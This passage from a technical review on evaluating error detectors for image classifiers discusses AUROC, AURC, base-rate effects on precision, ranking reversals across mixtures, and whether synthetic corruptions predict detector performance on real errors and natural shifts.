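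This threshold comes from *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026), a study of programs that check whether an AI system's output meets one of two requirements. In one test, 97% of the failed outputs met the requirement being checked and failed only the other one. A perfect checker of that requirement then had an AUROC of 0.515, below the 0.532 of an imperfect checker. By the paper's formula, if 91% of the errors are synthetic, a combined AUROC of 0.90 is compatible with any AUROC from 0 to 1 on the real ones. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing a checker separately on the failures it is meant to catch, which for an error detector means scoring the real errors on their own.

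### Winning in every group but losing on the mixture

Movahhedrad and colleagues proved that a detector that wins on every corruption type does not necessarily win on every mixture of them. This matters because the mix in use may change. One of their constructions can be described with three corruption types, with the classifier wrong half the time on each.

Detector A ranks every error above every correct prediction of the same image type, but it scores all noisy images above all blurred ones, and all blurred images above all foggy ones. Detector B correctly ranks 70.8% of pairs of an error and a correct prediction, whichever types they come from. On any single type, A's AUROC is 1 and B's is 0.708. An equal mix of the three types has nine equally common pairings of an error's type with a correct prediction's type. A ranks all pairs correctly in the three pairings within a type and in three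 of the six between types, and ranks all pairs incorrectly in the other three. Its AUROC on the mix is therefore 6/9, or 0.667, which is lower than B's 0.708.

A's AUROC is at least 0.75 on every mixture of two types, so checking only those mixtures would not reveal the problem. Movahhedrad and colleagues showed that, for any number of groups, one detector can outperform another on every mixture that leaves out at least one group and still do worse when all the groups are present.

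They therefore built an audit that searches for a mixture on which the winner loses. For a small number of groups, it can find the worst mixture exactly. For more groups, it tests a grid of mixtures whose shares are multiples of $1/m$ and allows for the gaps between grid points. If $\gamma_m$ is the winner's smallest lead on the grid and $b$ is its largest lead within a single group, its smallest lead $\gamma$ on any mixture satisfies

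$$\frac{m\gamma_m - b}{m-1} \le \gamma \le \gamma_m$$

Suppose $m = 4$ and the largest lead within a group is 0.05. If the smallest lead on the grid is 0.02, the lower limit is 0.01, and the audit certifies that the winner leads on every mixture. If the smallest lead on the grid is 0.01, the lower limit is −0.003, and the result is unresolved. A negative lead anywhere on the grid is a reversal.

Movahhedrad and colleagues applied the audit to ResNet-50 on the corrupted ImageNet photographs described earlier. They tested four detectors computed from the classifier's outputs: MSP, entropy, the gap between the two largest logits, and the energy score, which combines all the logits. They compared each of the six possible pairs at three severities, for a total of 18 comparisons. They chose the winner of each comparison using 316 photographs and ran the audit on 342 others.

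When the corruptions were grouped into the four standard families, 15 of the 18 comparisons had a single detector that won in every family, and the audit certified all 15. When each of the 15 corruption types was its own group, 14 comparisons had a single detector that won on every type. The audit certified 10 of these, left 3 unresolved and found a reversal in 1. The reversal was between the logit gap and the energy score at severity 5, where the original winner lost by at least 0.05.

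Chance may have contributed to that reversal. The search that found it used the second set of photographs. But none of the worst mixtures chosen on the first set produced a reversal of 0.01 or more on the second. All four detectors use the same logits, so they probably respond to corruption in similar ways. A comparison between MSP and a distance-based detector could be less stable.

Reversals were more common in a test of 35 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty on four tasks. In 239 pairs of methods, one method beat the other on every task, but in 66 of those pairs the winner lost on some mixture of tasks. Here, checking mixtures of two tasks was enough to find every reversal. The results depended on how the researchers defined a correct answer, so some reversals may not reflect real differences in detecting errors.

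Replacing each score with its rank within its own task removed all 66 reversals. Ranking gives a method's scores the same distribution in every group, so a method that wins in every group also wins on every mixture. However, the operator has to know which group each image belongs to, and the ranks no longer reflect that one group contains more errors. In the example with 10,000 clean and 10,000 altered images, ranking would reduce the AUROC from 1 to 0.88 even for a detector that separated all errors from all correct predictions.

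### How the base rate changes precision

The base rate also affects precision, the share of flags that are right. If recall is $R$, the false-alarm rate is $F$ and the base rate is $b$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{Rb}{Rb + F(1-b)}$$

Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate on both clean and altered images. Among the 10,000 altered images, it flags 3,600 errors and 300 correct predictions, so 92% of its flags are right. Among the 10,000 clean images, it flags 27 errors and about 499 correct predictions, so only 5% of its flags are right.

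| Base rate | Images flagged | Precision | Error rate among accepted predictions | Precision if the false-alarm rate were 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39% | 92% | 6.6% | 99% |
| 20% | 22% | 82% | 2.6% | 98% |
| 3% | 7.6% | 36% | 0.32% | 85% |
| 0.3% | 5.3% | 5% | 0.03% | 35% |

The 20% row is close to the result for the pooled test, which has 4,030 errors in 20,000 images. Reporting only this 82% precision would mislead an operator whose reviewers will find about one error in every 20 flags. For half the flags to be right at a 0.3% base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.27%.

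*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) rejects the argument, made by some researchers, that AUROC misleads for rare events by not showing how hard it is to achieve high precision and high recall together. The area under the precision-recall curve is usually lower than AUROC when events are rare, but only because the two measure different things. The precision-recall area also has the problem that, for a random detector, it roughly equals the base rate, so it would be about 0.4 on the altered images and 0.003 on the clean ones. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) notes that this area can therefore rise merely because a classifier makes more errors.

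AUROC has a weakness at low base rates because it gives false-alarm rates no operator could accept the same weight as acceptable ones. Suppose detector C scores half the errors above every correct prediction and ranks the other errors at random among the correct predictions. Detector D scores every error above the median correct prediction but cannot distinguish errors from the correct predictions above that median. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, C finds 15 of the 30 errors with about 10 false alarms, whereas D finds almost none.

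The forum post *PSA*, on detecting deception by language models, therefore recommends reporting recall at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. This would show the difference between C and D. At 0.1%, however, the threshold depends on only 10 of the 9,970 correct predictions, so the true false-alarm rate could be between about 0.05% and 0.18%.

### Which figures carry over to deployment

An error detector's recall, false-alarm rate and AUROC carry over to deployment, even if errors are more or less common there, as long as its scores for errors and its scores for correct predictions each have the same distribution as in the test. Statisticians call a stronger version of this assumption prior probability shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) defines it as a change in how common each class is while the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. For an error detector,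 the two classes are errors and correct predictions.

Even under this assumption, precision, coverage and the error rate among accepted predictions depend on the base rate of errors, so the evaluator has to recalculate them from the recall, the false-alarm rate and the base rate expected in use. AURC and e-AURC also change with the base rate. The evaluator can recalculate them by weighting the errors and correct predictions to match the proportions expected in use.

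Altered images often violate the assumption, because alteration can also change the scores of correct predictions. If the false-alarm rate is 5% on clean images and 20% on altered ones, the pooled test gives 10.6%, which is too high for clean images and too low for altered ones. If the operator will see only clean images, the evaluator should estimate the false-alarm rate from the 9,970 clean correct predictions. Synthetic errors should then be used only to estimate recall, provided that their scores match those of real errors.

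A detector that outputs a probability of error needs a further correction. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains how to adjust a probability to a new base rate. If $b_0$ is the base rate at which the detector's probabilities are accurate and $b_1$ is the base rate in use, then

$$\frac{P_1}{1-P_1} = \frac{P_0}{1-P_0} \cdot \frac{b_1/(1-b_1)}{b_0/(1-b_0)}$$

If the detector learned its probabilities on images with a 40% error rate, an output of 80% corresponds to a probability of only 1.8% when the error rate is 0.3%. Correcting for this difference does not change the ranking of the images, but an operator who flags everything above 50% would flag far fewer images after the correction.

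An operator can look for violations of the assumption without labelling any images. If the detector flags a share $\varphi$ of the images in use, the implied base rate is

$$b = \frac{\varphi - F}{R - F}$$

Different detectors or thresholds should all imply the same base rate of misclassifications. If their estimates differ significantly, *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) suggests that the assumption that only the base rate has changed may be wrong. For example, suppose a threshold with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 5.3% of images, which implies a base rate of about 0.35%. If a stricter threshold with 60% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 3%, which implies a base rate of about 3.4%, the distribution of scores among correctly classified or misclassified images has probably changed.

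This check can reveal large changes but cannot measure a base rate as low as 0.3%. With 10,000 unlabelled images, the estimate from the looser threshold has a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points, nearly as large as the base rate, even if recall and the false-alarm rate are known exactly.

### Why AURC is not comparable across accuracies

If a detector's scores are random, its AURC is about equal to the classifier's error rate, which is 0.003 on the clean images and 0.4 on the altered ones. Even a perfect detector has an AURC of 0.094 on the altered images, about 30 times worse than that of a random detector on the clean ones.

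With e-AURC, a perfect detector scores zero at any accuracy, but other detectors are still not on a common scale. From the approximation of the best value by Geifman and colleagues, a random detector for a classifier with accuracy $a$ has an e-AURC of about

$$-a \ln a$$

This is 0.003 on the clean images and 0.31 on the altered ones. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) give a similar example in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*. Two classifiers have accuracies of 20% and 80%, and each assigns the same confidence to all its predictions, so neither confidence score is useful. Their e-AURCs are about 0.32 and 0.18, so the more accurate classifier does better on this metric although the detectors are equally bad.

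Galil and colleagues compare 523 ImageNet classifiers by AUROC because accuracy does not directly affect it. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, consider such comparisons invalid. Each classifier gets different images wrong, so each detector has a different set of errors to find, and some sets are easier than others.

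The ten predictions used earlier to explain the metrics support this objection. Suppose the classifier also gets prediction 9 wrong, while all the scores stay the same.

| | Two errors | Three errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.875 | 0.952 |
| e-AURC (lower is better) | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.079 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.040 | 0.055 |

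AUROC and e-AURC improve because the new error already had a high error score, which makes it easy to detect. AURC and AUGRC get worse because the classifier makes more mistakes while the detector ranks the images exactly as before. In response to a similar experiment, Galil and colleagues say that AUROC does not simply reward lower accuracy. They are right, since an additional error with a low error score would reduce it. But the example still shows that AUROC can be higher for one classifier than for another without the detector being any better.

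A single summary score can also hide whether a system can reach the accuracy an operator needs. In the study by Galil and colleagues, EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a small vision transformer. Yet the transformer could exceed 95% accuracy by accepting fewer than half the images, while EfficientNet could not reach that level at any coverage. An operator with a required accuracy should compare the coverage each system can reach at that accuracy.

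This failure came from the way EfficientNet's confidence was calculated, not from its features. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* recalculated the confidence from the same logits, without retraining the network, and EfficientNet could then accept 55.3% of images with an error rate of 2%. The comparison between the two classifiers had therefore partly reflected how well each one's confidence was calculated.

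### Detectors that change the classifier

Some detection methods change the classifier's predictions. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs, so the predicted class may differ from the original network's. Jaeger and colleagues point out that such a method creates its own test set, because the failure labels change with the predictions.

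They compared this method with ConfidNet, a trained error predictor that leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. ConfidNet had the higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, AURC was 0.067 with dropout and 0.073 with ConfidNet, so dropout was the better system overall. On CIFAR-10, the AURCs were almost the same, at 0.0052 and 0.0053.

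The choice of metric can still affect such comparisons. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 detection methods on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets. The evaluator should therefore also report accuracy and AUROC to show where an improvement came from.

The number of missed errors is easier to interpret than recall. Suppose the original classifier makes 30 errors and its detector flags 27 of them, while a modified classifier makes 60 errors and its detector flags 56. The modified system has higher recall (93% against 90%) but misses four errors instead of three. For a fair comparison, both systems should flag the same number of images.

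The evaluator should also run the modified classifier on every clean and altered image, not only on those the original classifier got wrong. Otherwise, the test would miss the errors that the modification introduced. Even then, the results apply only to the classifiers and conditions tested. Guerin and colleagues warn that the same detection method may perform differently with another classifier or in another application.

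## Whether results on synthetic errors hold for real ones

Synthetic errors may resemble real ones in appearance, in how they rank classifiers, or in how they rank error detectors. Someone choosing a detector needs the detector rankings to match, and they may not match even when the images look alike and the classifier rankings agree. For example, a set of blurred images might look realistic and correctly show that one classifier is more accurate than another, but the detector that scores best on those images might not be the best at catching either classifier's real errors.

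The answer also depends on which real errors matter. The 30 errors in the running example come from ordinary test images. An operator may also face natural shifts, such as images from a new hospital, which can change the ranking of detectors.

### Appearance

*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) looks at confident errors on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, microscope images of cells and lung scans. In the real errors it shows, the images often had features typical of the wrong class. For example, at one clinic whose images were not in the training data, some malignant skin lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in training, and the classifier called them benign. A corruption could cause a similar mistake. Brightening a photograph of a malignant lesion made the skin look smoother, as it does in benign cases,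 and led to a confident error.

A corruption can therefore reproduce the cause of a real error. But these are only a few examples, and the researchers mostly picked the errors with the highest confidence, so we don't know how common such matches are.

Even if every synthetic image looks plausible, the set may contain different kinds of error in the wrong proportions. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) looked for MNIST test digits that could belong to more than one class. They inspected the 300 images with the highest entropy out of 10,000 and found only 18 that were possibly ambiguous. A search that gradually turns a 4 into a 9 can easily produce a larger share of ambiguous digits. The share among real errors is probably higher than 18 in 300, since most of those 300 images may have been classified correctly, but the evaluator would have to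 measure it.

### Classifier rankings

Most early work on this problem compared classifiers. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They wanted to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, because a more accurate classifier usually does better on shifted images too. Suppose one classifier falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but it has lost far more. They therefore defined the effective robustness of a classifier $f$ as

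$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{test}}(f)\bigr)$$

where $\beta$ gives the accuracy under the shift that one would expect from a standard classifier with the same test accuracy.

They then asked whether classifiers that were robust to synthetic changes were also robust on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The correlation was only 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial perturbations. For standard classifiers, ordinary test accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Similarly, in the comparison of real and synthetic occlusion described earlier, unoccluded images predicted the ranking better than most covers did.

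The choice of corruptions may explain part of the weak correlation. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, measured how much 40 corruptions overlapped. Two corruptions overlap if training a network on either one also makes it robust to the other. They sorted the corruptions by overlap into six groups, such as blurs, colour distortions and changes in lighting. They then built thousands of test suites and correlated the accuracy 21 networks lost on each suite with their losses on five natural test sets.

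| Corruptions in the suite | Mean correlation with natural test sets |
|---|---|
| 6, from two groups | 0.668 |
| 6, from three groups | 0.694 |
| 6, from all six groups | 0.716 |
| 18, three from each group | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.702 |

Larger suites and suites that covered more groups predicted natural shifts better. Giving some groups many more corruptions than others made the predictions worse. However, the improvement over ImageNet-C was small for a comparison based on 21 networks, and on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C did better, with a correlation of 0.857 against 0.785 for the balanced suites of 18.

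These correlations are much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, but the two results do not conflict. Laugros and colleagues used the raw loss of accuracy, whereas Taori and colleagues first removed what ordinary accuracy could explain. Both studies also used the networks of their time, and many current networks are trained on larger and more varied datasets. Taori and colleagues found that such training was the only method that improved robustness to several natural shifts, so the correlations may be different for current networks. The pathology study described above, which is more recent, also found only a moderate correlation between errors on corruptions and errors at new hospitals.

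Even a perfect correlation would not show which detector is better, because the ranking of classifiers depends on how many errors each one makes, and detectors are ranked by the scores they give those errors. A corruption could cause the right number of errors in every classifier but with much lower confidence than real errors, which would favour MSP.

### CANARY on corruptions and natural shifts

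The most detailed evidence on detectors comes from the tests of CANARY, the detector introduced earlier that combines MSP with a distance in feature space. Shin and Kim put the two signals on a common scale by comparing each with its values on correctly classified validation images. If $s_m$ is the share of those images with an MSP no higher than the new image's, and $s_r$ is the share with a larger distance, the combined confidence is

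$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$$

The weight $w$ ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, depending on the classifier. Shin and Kim chose it using only ordinary images, so they did not tune CANARY to either the corruptions or the natural shifts.

They tested five classifiers under 77 conditions each, for 385 combinations in all. Seventy-five of the conditions were the corrupted versions in ImageNet-C, and the other two were ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. ImageNet-A contains photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They ran a separate test on ObjectNet, which has photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings.

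CANARY matched or beat MSP on AUROC in 379 of the 385 cells, close to the 382 reported earlier for e-AURC, and was only very slightly worse in the other six. The table shows CANARY's AUROC gain over MSP in hundredths, so 0.42 means a rise of 0.0042.

| Classifier | ImageNet-C (average) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
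| ConvNeXt-B | 0.42 | 1.35 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| Swin-B | 0.77 | 1.13 | 1.91 | 1.46 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.84 | 1.56 | 2.80 | 1.74 |

The gains were larger on natural shifts than on corruptions, except on ObjectNet with ViT-B/16. The pattern is less clear when measured by e-AURC, because the gain on ImageNet-A was smaller than the average gain on corruptions for three of the five classifiers.

Ranking the five classifiers by how much CANARY helped them still gave the same order on corrupted images as on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. An evaluator with only corrupted images would have learned that CANARY helps and which classifiers it helps most, but would have underestimated how much. Ordinary validation images gave the same order, because CANARY helped most on the classifiers for which MSP was worst at detecting ordinary errors.

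The figures for all 385 cells are weak evidence about natural shifts, since 375 of the cells are corruptions. Each classifier's average covers 77 cells, and 75 of them (97%) are versions of the same photographs. This matters most for a detector called fDBD, which measures how close an image's features are to the boundaries between classes. The next table shows fDBD's AUROC minus MSP's, again in hundredths.

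| Classifier | ImageNet-C (average) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | −4.03 | +1.50 | +2.87 | −0.51 |
| ResNet-50 | −1.39 | −0.20 | +1.30 | +0.27 |
| ConvNeXt-B | −2.44 | +1.78 | +3.04 | +0.69 |
| Swin-B | −2.71 | +0.86 | +3.37 | +2.40 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | −2.25 | +1.31 | +3.77 | +1.63 |

fDBD did worse than MSP on corruptions with every classifier, but better in 13 of the 15 comparisons on natural shifts. On ImageNet-R it was the best of all 20 detectors for every classifier, ahead of CANARY. In the 77-cell average it nevertheless ranks below MSP every time. For Swin-B, that average is 0.804 for fDBD and 0.830 for MSP. If ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet each had equal weight, fDBD would win by 0.788 to 0.779. As with the reversals discussed in the previous section, the mix of test images decides the winner.

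Shin and Kim found a similar difference when they designed CANARY. A distance-based detector can compare an image with training images of all classes or only with those of the predicted class. When they combined the distance with MSP, this choice changed AUROC on ordinary validation images by only about 0.002, and they report that comparing with all classes is good enough for corruptions. On ImageNet-A, comparing with the predicted class improved on MSP for every classifier. Comparing with all classes helped less, and with ViT-B/16 it did worse than MSP alone.

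A likely reason is that a misclassified animal may have normal features for its true class. It then looks typical of the training set as a whole and unusual only for the predicted class. Someone who developed a detector using only corruptions would have had little reason to prefer the version that works better on natural shifts.

These results are limited evidence for the running example. Nobody altered the images in ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R for the test, but ImageNet-A contains deliberately selected failures and ImageNet-R includes paintings, so neither is a set of ordinary test photographs. The result for fDBD also depends on the task. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images with a ResNet-18, its average AUROC was 0.801, above MSP's 0.792.

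### Ordinary images, new subclasses and new hospitals

FD-Shifts, the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, compared detectors on ordinary images, corruptions and several natural shifts. One natural shift used broad classes made from CIFAR-100. The researchers left one narrower class out of each broad class during training, then tested on the omitted classes.

Some results support the use of corruptions. With convolutional networks, the ranking of 11 detectors by AURC on corrupted CIFAR-100 images had a correlation of 0.99 with their ranking on new subclasses and 0.82 with their ranking on ordinary images. Part of this agreement comes from the classifiers, because AURC also depends on accuracy and six of the 11 detectors used dropout, which changes the predictions.

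The results on synthetic and real errors no longer agreed with a vision transformer. The table compares the AURC of three scores (lower is better). The dropout score measures how much the outputs vary between runs of Monte Carlo dropout. Mahalanobis distance measures distance in feature space, accounting for how the features vary together.

| Score | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | New subclasses |
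|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.0142 | 0.0690 | 0.0700 |
| Dropout disagreement | 0.0139 | 0.0933 | 0.0760 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.0214 | 0.0834 | 0.1580 |

The methods rank differently in each column. Dropout does slightly better than MSP on ordinary images but worse under both kinds of shift, so here the corruptions revealed a weakness that the ordinary errors did not. Mahalanobis distance also does better than dropout on the corruptions, although its AURC on new subclasses is about twice dropout's.

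Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, also used both synthetic and natural shifts. Their synthetic test was CIFAR-10-C, and their natural one was Camelyon17, a set of microscope images for cancer detection in which the test images come from a different hospital. They measured how far the accuracy of accepted predictions falls below the best possible. If a classifier has accuracy $a$ and the detector accepts a share $c$ of predictions, the gap is

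$$\Delta(c) = \min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right) - \text{acc}(c)$$

where $\text{acc}(c)$ is the accuracy among the accepted predictions. The average of this gap over all coverages is the e-AURC.

The gap grew as the corruptions became more severe and was also larger on images from the new hospital. The results on corrupted images therefore correctly indicated that performance would decline. But e-AURC depends on accuracy, as explained earlier, so the gap can widen just because accuracy falls. The comparison also covers only the size of the gap, not the ranking of detectors, so it does not show whether the best detector on CIFAR-10-C would also be the best for a new hospital.

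The medical study by Bungert and colleagues does allow such a comparison. They tested nine detectors on ordinary images, on images with motion blur, elastic distortion, noise or altered brightness, and on natural shifts. The table gives rank correlations calculated from their published AURCs. A value of 1 means the detectors rank in the same order on both kinds of image, and −1 means the order is reversed.

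| Task and natural shift | Corrupted images and natural shift | Ordinary images and natural shift | Corrupted and ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new sources | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Skin lesions, new clinics | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Skin lesions, new lesion types | −0.56 | −0.28 | 0.58 |
| Cells, new batches | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Lung nodules, new nodule types | 0.81 | −0.51 | −0.53 |

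In three of the five rows, corrupted images predicted the ranking under a natural shift much better than ordinary images did. This is good evidence for using synthetic errors when the operator expects new hospitals or equipment. The last column gives weaker support for using them in the running example, where the real errors come from ordinary images. The rankings on corrupted and ordinary images agreed only moderately on three tasks and disagreed on lung nodules.

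The clearest reversal was on skin lesions. Two detectors that learn their confidence scores while the classifier trains were the worst under corruption, with AURCs of 0.0108 and 0.0146, compared with 0.0091 for MSP. They were the best on new lesion types, with 0.455 and 0.468, compared with 0.493 for MSP. But choosing them would gain an operator little, because nearly half the accepted predictions were wrong on average with any of the nine detectors.

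The rank correlations are rough because they compare only nine detectors, some of them closely related, and some of the methods change the classifier as well as the score. The averages hide differences within each shift. One detector beat all the others on skin images from one new clinic but did poorly on those from another. On chest X-rays, dropout made results worse for darkened images and better for brightened ones. A test with only one kind of corruption or one new clinic could therefore be misleading even if the images were completely realistic.

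### Ambiguous, adversarial, corrupted and invalid images

Weiss and colleagues compared 16 detectors on four kinds of difficult images. A generator made the ambiguous images by blending two classes, such as a 3 and an 8. Adversarial images had small deliberate alterations, corrupted images came from standard suites, and invalid images came from a different task, such as pictures of clothing given to a digit classifier. The table shows the AUROC of three detectors on the digit task, averaged over four network designs.

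| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| VAE reconstruction error | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

MSP was much better on ambiguous images, and the other two were better on everything else. Distance-based detectors gave ambiguous digits lower error scores than ordinary ones, partly because Weiss and colleagues had included ambiguous digits in the training data, which made them familiar. The results also varied by task. Reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance, when a clothing classifier was given digits as invalid images.

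These AUROCs measure how well a detector separates difficult images from ordinary ones, not how well it separates wrong predictions from right ones. A detector that responds only to image corruption can separate the images well but still be poor at detecting wrong predictions. This may explain why Mahalanobis distance did better than MSP on corrupted digits here but worse on corrupted images in FD-Shifts and in Shin and Kim's tests.

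The figures nevertheless show how strongly the winner can depend on the kinds of error in a test. Suppose a test set contains only corrupted and ambiguous digits, and $q$ is the share that are ambiguous. If the ordinary images stay the same, the AUROC of MSP is $0.78 + 0.18q$ and that of Mahalanobis distance is $0.87 - 0.56q$. They are equal when

$$q = \frac{0.87 - 0.78}{0.18 + 0.56} = 12\%$$

Mahalanobis distance does better than MSP when ambiguous images make up less than 12% of the errors, and worse when they make up more. An evaluator would therefore need to know their share of real errors quite precisely. If 4 of the 30 real errors are ambiguous, the 95% interval for the true share is 4% to 31%, which is too wide to show which detector is better.

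### Comparing the synthetic set with the 30 real errors

The published studies used other classifiers and other images, so an evaluator should also check the synthetic errors against the 30 real ones. Suppose there are 300 synthetic errors, each from a different photograph, and judges have already checked the labels of both sets. The evaluator can compare the two sets by confidence, confused classes and the ranking of detectors. But if the evaluator tried 15 corruptions and kept the one that best matched the real errors, a good match may be due to chance.

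**Confidence.** The evaluator sorts each set of errors by MSP and finds the largest difference between their cumulative distributions. If $F_r(x)$ and $F_s(x)$ are the shares of real and synthetic errors with an MSP of at most $x$, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses

$$D = \max_x |F_r(x) - F_s(x)|$$

At the 5% level, $D$ is significant if it exceeds about $1.36\sqrt{1/30 + 1/300} = 0.26$. Suppose half the synthetic errors have an MSP below 0.80. The difference at that point would be significant only if fewer than 24% or more than 76% of the real errors also had an MSP below 0.80. Making more synthetic errors would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only reduce the threshold to about 0.25.

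A difference too small for this test to detect can still matter. If the same correct predictions are used with both sets of errors, the AUROC of MSP could in principle differ between the sets by as much as $D$. Comparing the AUROCs directly is somewhat more precise. If both are 0.90, the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.08 to 0.08.

Synthetic and real errors can also be compared by which classes are confused. With ten classes, there are 90 possible pairs of true and predicted class, so most pairs will not occur among 30 real errors. It is better to count how many of the real errors fall in the most common synthetic pairs. Suppose the five most common pairs account for 60% of the synthetic errors. If they cover 15 of the 30 real errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 31% to 69%, which is consistent with both a good match and a poor one. If they cover only 6, the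 interval is 8% to 39%, and the two sets clearly differ.

The evaluator should also look for real confusions that the synthetic set lacks. If several real errors confuse 1 with 7 and no synthetic error does, the synthetic set has a gap, even if no statistical test is significant. A confusion that appears only in the synthetic set is weaker evidence of a mismatch, because a type of error that never occurs among 30 real errors could still make up almost 10% of all real errors.

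The most important comparison is between detector rankings on synthetic and real errors, because it bears directly on which detector to choose. Suppose detector A beats detector B on the synthetic errors. The evaluator then runs both on the 30 real errors and calculates the difference in AUROC. If the detectors' results are highly correlated, this difference has a standard error of about 0.024. If A leads by 0.02, the 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.07, so B could still be better at detecting real errors.

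The check can catch a large reversal but will usually miss a small one. If B is truly better on real errors by 0.02, A would still come out ahead on the 30 errors about 20% of the time, and B would have a significant lead only about 13% of the time. If B is truly better by 0.05, A would come out ahead only 2% of the time, and B's lead would be significant just over half the time.

Disagreement doesn't prove that the synthetic errors are bad, either. If two detectors truly differ by 0.02, two separate sets of 30 real errors would rank them differently about 32% of the time ($2 \times 0.20 \times 0.80$). Rankings from real and synthetic errors should disagree at least this often, even if the synthetic errors are perfect.

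An evaluator can test the method more strictly on a weaker classifier. A version with 97% accuracy makes 300 real errors on the same 10,000 images. The evaluator creates synthetic errors for this version in the same way and checks whether the detectors rank in the same order on them as on the real errors. With that many real errors, a reversal of 0.02 would be significant about three times in four. Failure would be a good reason not to rely on the method, though passing would not prove that it works for the 99.7% classifier, which makes different mistakes.

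### The case for and against synthetic errors

The main argument for synthetic errors is that they can be produced in large numbers. Most of CANARY's gains over MSP were below 0.02, and detecting a difference of 0.01 between two highly correlated detectors takes about 1,300 errors. At a 0.3% error rate, collecting that many real errors means labelling over 400,000 images. Few evaluators can label that many, so comparing good detectors would often be impossible without synthetic errors.

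Synthetic errors also let researchers control the cause. Bungert and colleagues changed only the brightness of chest X-rays, so they could see that dropout helped with brightened images and hurt with darkened ones. Real errors from a new hospital would mix differences in brightness with differences in equipment and patients. Knowing the cause also helps a developer repair a detector. But a controlled cause is useful for predicting performance only if it occurs in use.

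The main argument against synthetic errors is that generating more of them does not remove bias. MSP beats fDBD on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, but fDBD is better on ImageNet-R. Testing on more corrupted images would make an evaluator more confident in MSP without making it the better choice for ImageNet-R.

The bias does not always favour the same kind of detector, so the evaluator cannot easily correct for it. Corruptions made fDBD look worse relative to MSP than it was on most natural shifts. In FD-Shifts, they made Mahalanobis distance look better relative to MSP than it was on new subclasses.

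Even very poor results on synthetic errors do not always justify rejecting a detector. With ResNet-50, ReAct had AUROCs of about 0.24 on corruptions, 0.23 on ImageNet-R and 0.26 on ObjectNet, so rejecting it based on the corruption results would have been right. But with ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.37 and 0.46 on the four families of corruption and 0.80 on ObjectNet, close to MSP's 0.82. It scored 0.35 on ImageNet-R, so its results also differed between the two natural shifts.

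Synthetic errors seem more reliable for comparing detectors that use the same information. In Shin and Kim's results, MSP was better than the largest logit, which was better than the energy score, with all five classifiers, on every family of corruption and on all three natural shifts. These scores are all computed from the logits. GEN, which like MSP is based on the softmax outputs, is an exception. It was worse than MSP on every family of corruption but slightly better on ImageNet-R with three of the five classifiers.

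The evidence against relying on synthetic errors alone is stronger for detectors that use different information, such as MSP and a feature distance. The reversals in these studies were often larger than the differences an evaluator would want to measure. If such detectors score similarly on synthetic errors, the evaluator would do better to spend the remaining budget on labelling more real images than on making more synthetic ones.
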